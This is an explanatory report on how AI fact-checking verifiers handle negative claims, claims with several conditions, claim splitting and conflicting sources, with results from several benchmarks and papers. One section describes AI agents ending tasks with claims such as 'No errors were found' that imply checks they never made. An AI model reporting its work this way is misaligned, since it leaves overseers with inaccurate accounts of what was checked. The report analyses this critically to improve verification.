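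Despite that average, the same combination did poorly when the wording was implicit. On pairs that contrast complete with partial evidence, it got 100% right with explicit wording, 99% with paraphrased wording, 76% with adversarial wording and 15% with implicit wording. With implicit wording, Haiku answered "no" correctly for 93% of the complete sources and wrongly for 78% of the partial ones, so replacing "master index" with "highlights digest" changed its answers little. When certificates were wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of what the evidence covered.

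The gold labels come from the benchmark's metadata rather than human annotators. Some readers might also treat an "activity feed", one of the partial sources, as complete. They would be less likely to make that mistake with a "highlights digest".

The other part of CROWN-QA uses 533 sets of real documents, 266 from conference proceedings and 267 from US drug labels. In one set, the question is whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the full section, one complete subsection, or the "Highlights" at the top of the label. The phrase appears in none of them. These are the shares of correct answers, in per cent, with the rule and reasoning:

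| Evidence | Correct answer | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings: both collections in full | Certified negative | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Proceedings: one collection in full | Unknown | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Proceedings: some titles from both | Unknown | 67 | 28 | 3 |
| Drug label: full section | Certified negative | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Drug label: one subsection | Unknown | 100 | 100 | 100 |
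| Drug label: Highlights | Unknown | 97 | 85 | 100 |

The Highlights include an explicit warning that they do not contain all the information a prescriber needs, while the selection of conference titles gives only implicit signs that it is incomplete. The models mostly heeded the explicit warning, so publishers and toolmakers could prevent many of these errors by stating what a list leaves out. All three models are small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may detect subtler signs. But even a model that interpreted every source description correctly would usually have to answer "unknown" after an ordinary web search, because ten search results are rarely a complete record.

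### "No evidence of an effect" and "evidence of no effect"

In science reporting, a special case of the same problem occurs when readers mistake a trial too small to detect a benefit for proof that the treatment does not work. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned of this mistake in a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal*, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

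Suppose two trials test whether a drug prevents deaths, one with 100 patients in each group and the other with 10,000. In both trials, 10% of patients in each group die, so neither shows a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 8 deaths prevented to 8 caused per 100 patients in the small trial, and from about 0.8 prevented to 0.8 caused in the large one. The small trial therefore can't rule out that the drug prevents most deaths, while the large trial rules out that it prevents one or more deaths per 100 patients.

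| Claim | Small trial alone | Large trial alone |
|---|---|---|
| The trial found no significant reduction in deaths. | Supported | Supported |
| The drug does not prevent as many as 1 death per 100 patients. | Undetermined | Supported |
| There is no evidence that the drug prevents deaths. | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The last claim is about every study of the drug, so neither trial can support it. Supporting it requires a search of the literature, just as the claim about solar power requires a search of 500 papers. Writers often use "no evidence" for all three claims, and a verifier that matches wording could approve any of them because a source contains a sentence such as "We found no evidence that the drug reduces deaths".

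Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that the usual significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. Halsey recommends other methods to biologists who want to show that an effect is absent. Confidence intervals and equivalence tests can show that an effect is too small to matter, as in the large trial. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if there is no effect with how probable they are if there is one.

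*Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* applied Bayes factors to 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On average, the evidence for "no effect" was strong, but it varied greatly and was generally stronger in larger samples. A verifier therefore needs the sample size or the interval to judge how strongly "no significant difference" supports a claim of no effect, and a search preview may not include either.

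Scientists disagree about such cases. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises researchers for rejecting three hypotheses about the harmful effects of viral infection in wild salmon because their experiment's results were not statistically significant. This matters for policy because people disagree about whether one of the viruses threatens wild populations.

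The opposite error is to claim less than the data support. Some researchers had linked a virus called XMRV to chronic fatigue syndrome. Others later tested samples without knowing which came from patients, did not find the virus, and used the phrase "absence of evidence" in their paper's title. *A cautionary tale of virus and disease* argues that they had found "firm evidence of absence". A verifier that relied on the title would wrongly reject a claim that the study's data supported. These disputes concern human researchers, so they don't show how often verifiers make either error.

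Writers can make negative claims easier to check by stating their scope. The review *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy* sorts its negative claims into three grades: "not identified by our search", "not reported in an identified study" and "testable but not yet tested". It states that a search can support only the first. It also gives the date of its last search, 24 September 2026, so a single earlier paper with the missing measurement would refute the claim. A verifier could repeat that search, or read a named study to check that it did not report a result, whereas "Nobody has ever measured this" does not identify a search or study to check.

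### Noticing that something is missing

Even when a verifier has the complete record, it must detect what is absent from it. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked which were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, had an average F1 score of 71 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 42.

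Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tested scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores on the original task by 36% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, which finds information by matching against the words in a text, so a deleted line leaves nothing to match. However, the original document still contained the line, so a model could find the deletion by checking each original line against the copy.

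A newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did this far better when *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about a format for describing AI tests, reran AbsenceBench. Its F1 score was about 99 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only 23 or 45 on code, depending on the prompt. The low code scores came more from false alarms than from missed lines, because the model found over 90% of the missing lines but listed 13 to 26 per document when fewer than four were missing on average. The comparison with the 2025 results is imperfect because the first attempt at the rerun went badly, and the researchers then divided the work into chunks and repeated some of them.

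Verifiers rarely have two nearly identical documents to compare. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic task, in which an AI judge checks another AI's note on a medical consultation against the transcript. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and recorded how often the judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give a rate of 0.50. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79–0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50–0.63 when it was a missing fact.

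Asking the judge to look for omissions, polling it eight times and optimising its prompt did not make it usable on single notes. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each appeared in the note did help. This replaced a single question about whether anything was missing with dozens about whether a particular fact was present. One version of the method caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones. Another, a single prompt with room to reason, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. The eight original judges had no room to reason, so their scores probably understate what the same model could do. Fox's company, Composo, runs judges of this kind in production.

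Lists pose a similar problem. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to review lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered them only 10–15% of the time, although they readily suggested other additions. A frontier model detected wrongly included answers at a rate well above its false-alarm rate, but it detected missing answers at a rate indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate.

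The difficulty also persists in recent models that work with images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on pictures of objects with an essential part removed. The models correctly reported that the part was not visible in 40–70% of cases (47% for GPT-6.1 Sol), compared with 98% for people. This task differs from comparing documents, since a model may report a part without evidence because it expects the part to be there. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that newer models are reliable at noticing absence in general.

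### When silence never refutes a claim

Some developers avoid the problem by forbidding verifiers to infer anything from a missing record, as the verifier prompt of *LLMpedia* does. The rule keeps verifiers from rejecting true claims about obscure subjects, which Wikipedia often omits.

Its main cost is that invented details are hard to refute. Suppose a model makes up a prize for a little-known chemist. Hardly any source would state that she did not win it, so the claim would almost always be undetermined. In an audit of articles that GPT-5-mini had written on subjects Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% undetermined. *LLMpedia* defines precision as

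supported ÷ (supported + refuted)

which leaves out the undetermined claims and gives an average of 97.1%. A reader who saw only that figure could easily overestimate how much of the text had support.

As the articles moved further from the starting topic, the undetermined share of claims rose from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%. *LLMpedia* concludes that the model was not making more false claims and that the evaluation could not check the model's knowledge. That may be right, but a model that invented more details about obscure subjects would produce the same pattern under this rule. If half of the undetermined claims in the main audit were false, the share of false claims would be about 16% instead of 1.2%.

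The rule also blocks legitimate negative claims. The official list of Nobel laureates is complete, so a chemist's absence from it shows that she never won. A verifier that applies the rule consistently would still label "She never won a Nobel Prize" undetermined, which is under-closure.

In principle, a better rule would let a missing record support a negative claim whenever the source covers everything within the claim's scope. But the CROWN-QA results suggest that small models would then accept many negative claims based on partial lists. As a compromise, developers could specify which sources are complete, such as official registers and full indexes, and apply the strict rule to all others.

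### "No errors were found"

AI agents often finish a task with a negative claim, such as "No errors were found" or "No other file uses this function". "No errors were found" is literally true even if the agent never looked for any, but readers will assume that it looked, and probably that it looked everywhere. A verifier that finds no errors in the agent's log could therefore pass a claim that badly misleads the reader.

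The rule from CROWN-QA also applies to claims that a program has no errors. If an agent makes this claim after thoroughly testing only one of the program's four modules, its evidence is like the main-track index, complete but for too narrow a scope. If it tests a few functions from every module, its evidence is like the page of search results, which covers the right scope incompletely. The agent may not know which situation it is in, because a tool's output can leave out the limits of a search. Jeffries (2026) found in *Who Verifies the Tools?* that this omission can mislead both agents and verifiers.

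When the checks are a random sample, statistics can put a limit on what the agent missed. *Missing data as data* describes the rule of three: if an event does not occur in n observations, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. The 3 comes from asking which error rate p would leave a 5% chance of seeing no errors:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Suppose an agent checks 60 of 2,000 records at random and finds no errors. The error rate could still be as high as 5%, or about 100 records. If each check catches only half of the errors it encounters, the limit doubles to 10%, or about 200 records. If the agent chose the 60 easiest records instead of a random sample, the calculation does not apply.

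"I checked 60 of the 2,000 records, chosen at random, and found no errors" is therefore more useful than "No errors were found". A verifier can compare the number and the method of selection with the log, provided that the log records every check, including those that failed. A reader can then decide whether it is acceptable that as many as 100 records could be faulty.

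## Claims with several conditions: scientific statements that are only partly supported

An agent's report that "I checked 60 of the 2,000 records, chosen at random, and found no errors" is true only if the number checked, the random selection and the result are all as stated. Scientific claims often combine conditions in the same way. A sentence about a medical trial may specify the drug, the dose, the patients and how long the effect lasted, and it is false if any of these is wrong. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models check every condition or only the most prominent one.

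### Strict checking and the shortcut

A strict verifier accepts a claim only if the evidence supports all of its conditions. A quicker procedure picks the most salient condition, the one that a single passage addresses most directly, and accepts the claim if the evidence supports that. If E is the evidence, c₁ to cₙ are the conditions, c* is the most salient of them and ⊨ means "entails", the rules are:

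- Strict checking: accept if E ⊨ c₁ and E ⊨ c₂ and … and E ⊨ cₙ
- Salient-condition checking: accept if E ⊨ c*

Older test sets can't show which rule a model follows. Their makers usually created false claims by changing the most prominent part of a true one, for example by altering a number, reversing a trend or swapping a name. A model following either rule would reject the false claim and accept the original. To tell the rules apart, Liu and colleagues needed false claims whose most prominent part was true.

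| Type of claim | Prominent condition | Another condition | Strict checking | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | Supported | Supported | Accept | Accept |
| Older false claim | Contradicted | Supported | Reject | Reject |
| New false claim | Supported | Contradicted | Reject | Accept |

Each false claim started from a true claim in one of three existing test sets, which cover breast cancer trials, tables from computer science papers, and charts. For each true claim, GPT-5-mini wrote five facts from the source, three statements that each combined at least two of the facts, and three conclusions that each combined at least two of the statements. It then altered one statement or conclusion, left the facts unchanged, and wrote a false claim based on the altered version.

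Many of the resulting claims are false because they widen the scope of a true one. For example, one trial admitted only Japanese women with a certain type of breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. In the false version, the cancer type and tumour size are the same, but women of any ethnic background could enrol. Another true claim is based on a chart in which one image-recognition model beats another by a wide margin at a single noise level. In the false version, it does so at most noise levels.

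One of the researchers reviewed the claims and discarded about 15%, mostly because they were ambiguous. Some of the remaining labels may still be disputable. One altered conclusion, based on a table, is that models using the TVmax method "consistently achieve the highest accuracy across all attention settings". The table has three settings. A TVmax model comes first in two of them, and the third doesn't include one. On one natural reading, the table therefore neither supports the conclusion nor contains a counterexample. The claim about Japanese women has a different weakness. A single line of the eligibility criteria refutes it, although GPT-5-mini was told to write claims that only a combination of passages could refute.

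### Results on trials, tables and charts

All eight commercial models rejected fewer of the new false claims than of the older ones in all three test sets. For four of these models, the table shows the percentage of older false claims rejected, followed by the percentage of new ones.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
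| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |

GPT-5.4 lost between 2 and 5 points. Its loss on tables was about four claims in 200, which could be chance. Gemini 3.0 Flash lost between 13 and 27 points and accepted about 70 of the 180 new false claims about charts. The new claims tend to be longer, but length doesn't explain the losses. When the researchers rewrote some of the older false claims in a longer, more formal style, the models rejected them about as often as before.

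Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the shortcut is the models' default procedure is too strong. A model that always used it would have accepted all of the new false claims, but every commercial model rejected at least half. The results fit better with models that check most conditions but sometimes stop early. Larger models seem to stop early less often. In the open Qwen3 family, the gap in rejection rates between old and new claims generally narrowed with model size, though the 32-billion-parameter version still rejected only 73.4% of the new claims about trials, compared with 93.6% of the older ones.

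### Facts without their combination

A model could accept a false claim because it overlooked a relevant fact, or because it had the facts and failed to combine them. To find out which, Liu and colleagues gave the models the five facts alongside the document. The models did not consistently improve. They rejected about as many of the new false claims about trials as before, slightly more about tables, and fewer about charts.

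Adding the statements that combined the facts helped in all three sets. When the models also received the correct conclusions, they rejected nearly all the false claims about trials and tables, but on charts they only returned to their starting level. The near-perfect scores aren't surprising, since a model that has the correct conclusion only needs to notice that the claim differs from it. The fact that the bare facts did so little is more informative, because it suggests that a verifier could retrieve every relevant passage and still pass a false claim.

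Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, found a more extreme version of this problem. In one example, a patient with severe kidney disease takes a dose of the diabetes drug metformin that is dangerous for such patients. The models had to judge a statement that the treatment would control the patient's blood sugar and protect the kidneys. Six models answered direct questions about facts of this kind correctly 92% of the time on average. On tasks that required combining the drug, dose, diagnosis and schedule, they gave the expected answer, "contradiction", only 4% of the time.

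Random guessing among the three possible answers would have scored about 33%, so the models were consistently choosing a different answer. Jullien and colleagues attribute this to the models checking conditions in pairs instead of all together. However, the task had only ten examples, all from one template, and the expected answer is debatable because a dose can be unsafe for a patient's kidneys and still lower their blood sugar.

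### The trade-off between the two errors

If models skip conditions, an obvious remedy is to instruct them to check every one. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five different prompts. The most lenient and the strictest both told it to split the claim into parts, but the most lenient told it to reject the claim only if the evidence contradicted a part, while the strictest told it to reject the claim if any part lacked support.

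Stricter prompts made Gemini accept fewer false claims but also fewer true ones. The five prompts lay along a single curve on a graph of the share of true claims accepted against the share of false ones accepted. Even with the strictest prompt, Gemini did worse on the new false claims than on the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the ordinary prompt, lay on the same curve near Gemini's results with stricter prompts. The researchers infer that the two models reason about equally well but differ in how cautious they are.

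The results on clinical trials, with the ordinary prompt, show what that difference means:

| Model | True claims accepted | New false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 11.3% |

If a developer has 900 true claims and 100 false ones of the new kind, switching from Gemini to Claude would catch about 12 more of the false claims but also reject about 94 more of the true ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The switch might be justified for warnings about drug doses, but probably not for a tool that flags sentences for a busy editor.

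But the curve does not limit every model. GPT-5.4 accepted more true claims than Claude and fewer of the new false ones in all three test sets. The differences are small, between half a point and five points, but they suggest that a better model can reduce both errors at once. Training the much smaller Qwen3-8B on the new kind of claim made it reject more claims instead of reducing both errors.

### When splitting a claim preserves its meaning

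Most verifiers split text into atomic claims before they check anything, which ought to stop them from skipping conditions. They then need a rule for combining the verdicts. The prompt in *CLATTER* (2025) contains the usual one, which is that a claim is supported if the document entails all of its components and unsupported otherwise. For a claim C with parts p₁ to pₙ, this rule is reliable only if two things hold:

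- p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ ⊨ C. The parts together entail the claim. Otherwise, a false claim can pass.
- C ⊨ pᵢ for every part. The claim entails each part. Otherwise, a true claim can fail.

A verifier can check a plain conjunction by checking each part separately, because the whole is true exactly when all its parts are. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of the claim that a prime minister "announced a $50B stimulus and the unemployment rate fell to 3.8%", where the parts are the announcement and the unemployment rate.

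Quantifiers can break the equivalence even when the sentence looks like a plain conjunction. As Coppock and Champollion (2025), in *Invitation to Formal Semantics*, point out, "John smokes and drinks" means the same as "John smokes and John drinks", but "Somebody smokes and drinks" does not mean "Somebody smokes and somebody drinks". The second sentence would be true if one person smoked and another drank:

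- Somebody smokes and drinks: ∃x (smokes(x) ∧ drinks(x))
- Somebody smokes and somebody drinks: ∃x smokes(x) ∧ ∃x drinks(x)

Partee (2011), in *Formal Semantics*, recalls that the rules linguists used in the 1960s to derive one sentence from another preserved meaning for names but not for quantifiers such as "every". One rule replaced a repeated phrase with a pronoun, so "Every candidate voted for every candidate" became "Every candidate voted for himself". A verifier that replaces pronouns with the phrases they refer to can make the reverse mistake, turning the second sentence into the first.

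The table shows how natural-looking splits go wrong.

| Claim | Faulty split | Situation that exposes it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trial was large and found a benefit. | Some trial was large. Some trial found a benefit. | Only a small trial found a benefit. | Over-acceptance |
| Every trial was large or lasted a year. | Every trial was large. Every trial lasted a year. | Half were large, and the other half lasted a year. | Over-rejection |
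| The two doses did not both work. | The low dose did not work. The high dose did not work. | The high dose worked. | Over-rejection |
| Only the high dose worked. | The high dose worked. | The low dose worked too. | Over-acceptance |
| The drug relieved more pain than aspirin. | The drug relieved pain. Aspirin relieved pain. | Aspirin relieved more. | Over-acceptance |
| Patients recovered because they took the drug. | Patients took the drug. Patients recovered. | They would have recovered anyway. | Over-acceptance |

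Checking facts one by one can also miss relations between sentences. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built misleading stories only by rearranging true statements. They tested how well evaluators could tell these from accurate stories, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Evaluators that checked facts one by one scored below 65%, and so did language models that judged the whole text.

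Some developers write rules for splitting claims to prevent particular errors. The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) requires "not" to stay with the relation it negates. The splitter in *TRUST Agents* (2026) produces the parts of a claim, a logical formula that records how they fit together, and a list of causal links. If the split fails, it keeps the claim whole. But developers don't share a definition of an atomic claim. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9.

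### An example with "except"

Consider the claim "No trial except the smallest found a benefit in older patients". Trinh, in *Exceptives and cardinality*, describes what readers infer from "all students except John and Mary came to the meeting": John and Mary are students, neither of them came, and all the other students did. By the same pattern, the claim about trials means that the smallest trial found a benefit in older patients and that no other trial did:

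B(s) ∧ ∀x ((trial(x) ∧ x ≠ s) → ¬B(x))

where s is the smallest trial and B(x) means that x found a benefit in older patients. This split preserves the meaning. Suppose there are five trials, A to E, and A is the smallest:

| Trials that found a benefit in older patients | The smallest trial did | No other trial did | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| A and D | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted |
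| None | Contradicted | Supported | Contradicted |
| A, but D's results are missing | Supported | Undetermined | Undetermined |

A verifier that looked up only the smallest trial would accept the claim in the first, second and fourth cases, but would be right only in the first. A splitter that separated the exception from the rest of the claim would cause the opposite error. It would produce "No trial found a benefit in older patients" and "The smallest trial found a benefit in older patients", which contradict each other, so the verifier would reject the claim whatever the evidence showed.

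The phrase "in older patients" also has to stay in both parts. If the splitter dropped it from the second part, and trial D had found a benefit only in younger patients, the verifier would reject a true claim.

The part about the other trials is still hard to check. The verifier could split it into one claim per trial, but it usually extracts claims before it searches, when it doesn't yet have a list of the trials. Once it has found B, C, D and E, it also needs a complete record of trials to rule out a sixth.

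### The Alignment Bottleneck

Splitting a claim into parts helps only if the verifier finds the right evidence for each part, even when the split preserves the claim's meaning. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. A language model split the rumours into 1,169 parts. Three annotators labelled each part true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label.

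The researchers then asked Qwen3-14B whether each rumour was true or false. Its macro-F1 was 0.564 when they gave it the whole claim with all the evidence. In the other conditions, they also gave it the parts of the claim, each with either a repeated copy of all the evidence or only the sentences that the annotators had matched to that part. Each part also came either with or without a verdict.

| Verdicts on the parts | Repeated evidence | Matched evidence |
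|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| No verdicts | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Qwen's own verdicts | 0.434 | 0.596 |

Splitting claims clearly helped when Qwen had both matched evidence and correct verdicts. With matched evidence but no verdicts, it did slightly worse than when it saw the whole claim. A verifier in practical use usually has neither, since it must judge the parts itself and nobody has selected the evidence for it. The closest condition in the table scored 0.434, far below whole-claim checking. The bottom row covers fewer claims than the others, so that comparison is rough.

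On two other datasets, the researchers gave Qwen the parts with repeated evidence and no verdicts. Macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and from 0.737 to 0.725 on COVID-Fact, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Surprisingly, Qwen reached only 0.627 even with the correct verdict on every part. If the rumours were plain conjunctions, it would only have had to check whether any part was false. Qwen may combine verdicts badly, but the labels could also be inconsistent. The labels for whole rumours came from an earlier dataset, whereas the annotators judged the parts using only articles from within two days of the event. Accurate verdicts on the parts might therefore not match the label for the whole rumour.

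Akhter and colleagues also argue that it is safer for a verifier to answer "unverified" than to guess. They compared Qwen's verdicts on the parts with those of a smaller, specially trained model that answered "unverified" more than twice as often. The final scores were nearly the same (0.434 and 0.442 with repeated evidence, 0.596 and 0.584 with matched evidence), so the experiment offers little support for that advice.

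### Whole sentences or better splits?

One response to these problems is to have a strong model judge the whole sentence instead of splitting it, which keeps "only", "except" and "because" in place. But this doesn't make the model check every condition, since the models that Liu and colleagues tested with the ordinary prompt were already reading whole claims.

Whole-sentence checking can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) asked small open models for a verdict and the passage that justified it, then used another program to test whether the passage entailed the claim. On FEVER, Gemma2-9B's verdicts were 88.7% accurate, but only about half of its "supported" verdicts cited a passage that passed this test. Gemma may sometimes have relied on evidence it didn't cite, but a person checking its work would have only the cited passage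 to judge by.

Splitting each claim by who, what, when, where, why and how reduced Gemma's accuracy on FEVER by 27.6 points compared with checking the whole sentence. Dey and Collomosse then had the models split the claim, collect a passage for each part, and check the evidence against the full claim before giving a verdict. In the comparisons where splitting had reduced accuracy, this method recovered 53% of the loss on average. Gemma's accuracy on FEVER rose from 61.1% to 78.7%. That was still ten points below whole-sentence checking, but 59% of its "supported" verdicts now had a passage that entailed the claim.

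A verifier also needs to check that the supporting passages describe the same event, because separate passages can each support part of a claim without doing so. Suppose a company bought a factory in Ohio in 2019 and another in Texas in 2021. A verifier that looked separately for the buyer, the place and the year could find support for every part of "The company bought a factory in Texas in 2019". But the claim is false, because neither purchase was both in Texas and in 2019.

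Better splitting would remove some errors, but how much it helps depends on the rest of the system. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which trains a model to split claims, still found cases in which the splitter left a complex statement whole and the verifier passed it on partial evidence. For claims about structured data, developers can replace the list of parts with a logical formula that a program evaluates. *SoK* describes a collection of 43,821 claims with formulas that can express comparisons and counts. A program checks them against a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and the relations between them. The program can't skip the exception in "No trial except the smallest", but a model still has to translate the sentence into a formula correctly, and the database has to include all the trials.

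## Claims about sources that disagree

Even a verifier that finds every trial of a drug needs a rule for claims that some trials support and others contradict. Many verifiers pass a claim if at least one retrieved document supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker et al., 2026) attributes this rule to FActScore, which treats all the documents as a single source. The rule works for a claim that some study found a result, but not for claims about a whole body of research, which AI-written text often makes.

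| Claim | What has to be true | Does one supporting study settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A study found that the drug relieves pain. | At least one study found this | Yes |
| Most studies find that the drug relieves pain. | More than half of the studies found this | No |
| Experts agree that the drug relieves pain. | Few experts dispute it | No, though a survey of experts might |
| The drug relieves pain. | It does, whatever studies have reported | Only if the study is strong and other studies don't outweigh it |

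The claim "Studies show that the drug relieves pain" is harder to classify. Two studies are enough to make the plural literally correct, but most readers would assume that the research as a whole supports the conclusion. "Show" also implies that the result is right, which "report" would not.

The extraction step can erase these differences. If it shortens "Most studies find that the drug relieves pain" to "The drug relieves pain", the verifier never checks whether most studies found this.

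### Checking each document separately

ConflictScore keeps the documents apart. A language model compares every atomic claim with every document and labels the document "support", "contradict" or "irrelevant". Let D⁺ be the set of documents that support a claim and D⁻ the set that contradict it. The claim is conflicted if neither set is empty. Two measures then summarise the whole text, and lower is better for both:

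- CS-C = conflicted claims ÷ all claims
- CS-R = the average, over all claims, of |D⁻| ÷ (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues illustrate CS-C and CS-R with a response that contains six claims. Each claim has at least one supporting document, so the response's FActScore would be a perfect 1.0. Four of the claims also have a contradicting document, which gives a CS-C of 4/6, or 0.67. The CS-R is 0.38. It averages over all six claims, and the two undisputed claims count as zero, so the other four must average about 0.57. For those four, more than half of the documents that took a side typically contradicted the claim, yet all four would pass a rule that requires only one supporting document.

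A text can have a low CS-C and still be inaccurate. If every document contradicts a claim, D⁺ is empty and the claim does not count as conflicted. A text containing only such claims would get a CS-C of 0, the best possible score, but a CS-R of 1, the worst.

Writers score better on the measures when they mention exceptions. The claim "Everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with documents that advise some people with severe allergies against it. A claim that recommends vaccination but names this exception conflicts with neither those documents nor the ones that recommend vaccination. This works only if the labelling prompt defines support to include documents that back only part of a claim.

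### Can models detect the conflicts?

ConflictBench contains 2,293 items assembled from existing datasets. Each item consists of a claim and several documents, and the model has to decide whether the claim is conflicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 93% of the items. It detected 90% of the conflicts and correctly found no conflict in 98% of the items without one, so about 127 of its 150 errors were missed conflicts.

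The 98% figure overstates performance because, in more than 90% of the items without a conflict, the claim comes with one supporting document and two random, unrelated ones. The other 79 items come from real web searches on controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Gemini wrongly reported a conflict in 16% of these, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 29%.

The researchers inspected 50 of Gemini's errors and attributed 28 to gold labels that were wrong or out of date. If the same share applied to all 150 errors, Gemini's real accuracy would be about 97%, but that assumes Gemini was right whenever the label was wrong. One of the 28 items pairs the claim that surfing will become an Olympic sport with a passage about sports that applied for inclusion in 2008. The passage, as quoted, does not mention surfing. The gold label was "support" and Gemini answered "contradict",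 but "irrelevant" would have been better than either. Another 11 errors involved documents that contain arguments for both sides.

### Asking for balance

If models can detect disagreement, a prompt might get them to report it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave three models 100 sets of conflicting documents and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. One prompt did not mention conflict, another briefly told the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and the third gave detailed rules, including a rule to attribute information to its source. The table shows the average CS-C.

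| Model | No instruction | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims were conflicted regardless of the prompt, and the detailed rules made Qwen3 slightly worse. The way conflict is measured may partly explain this. A balanced report might say that one study found a benefit and another did not. The researchers suspect that splitting such a report into atomic claims produces two conflicted claims. If so, the scorer is wrong to count them as conflicted, because "Study A found a benefit" is true whatever Study B found.

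Showing a model the specific conflicts in its answer helped more. Four models used ten search results to answer questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They then received a list of conflicts and answered again, and their accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. Simply telling the models to pay attention to the evidence produced part of that gain.

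In one case, the feedback led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, it first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It then changed its answer because several documents said that chewing it was illegal too.

### Four studies for, three against

Suppose a verifier finds ten studies of a painkiller. Four found that it relieves pain, three found that it does not, and three measured only side effects.

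| Claim | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some studies found that the drug relieves pain. | 4 studies | Supported |
| Most studies that measured pain found that the drug relieves it. | 4 of 7 (57%) | Supported |
| Most studies of the drug found that it relieves pain. | 4 of 10 (40%) | Contradicted |

Writers who say "most studies" rarely specify the total they mean. Seven is the more natural total here, because a study that never measured pain could not have found relief. Even then, 57% is borderline for readers who expect "most" to mean more than a bare majority. The ten studies may also be a small part of the literature, in which case neither calculation is enough to settle a claim about all studies.

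Verifiers' rules lead to different verdicts on the plain claim "The drug relieves pain", even with the same seven studies. Under the one-document rule, the claim is supported. The prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026) allows "support" only if nothing in the search results contradicts the claim. It requires "not enough evidence" when results support and contradict the same part, which would be the verdict here.

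*FactReview* (2026) describes a paper-reviewing system that lets users choose how many of the checks on a scientific claim must find sufficient support. The lenient setting requires one, the moderate setting two-thirds, and the strict setting all of them. If each study counted as a check, a claim supported by four of seven studies would pass the lenient setting but fail the moderate one, which would require five. But the claim would probably fail at every setting, because the system also doesn't label a claim "supported" while a contradiction remains unresolved.

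### Why a correct count can mislead

Even if a verifier identifies the right studies and counts them correctly, the count can be a poor guide to whether the drug works. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for medical reviewers, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) warn that phrases such as "most studies found" are often an informal version of a method called vote counting.

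In conventional vote counting, a reviewer sorts studies by whether they found a significant positive result, a significant negative result, or no significant result, and takes the largest group as the answer (Viechtbauer 2016, lecture slides). The statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin, who published a paper on vote counting in 1980, showed that this method can become less likely to detect a real effect as the number of studies grows.

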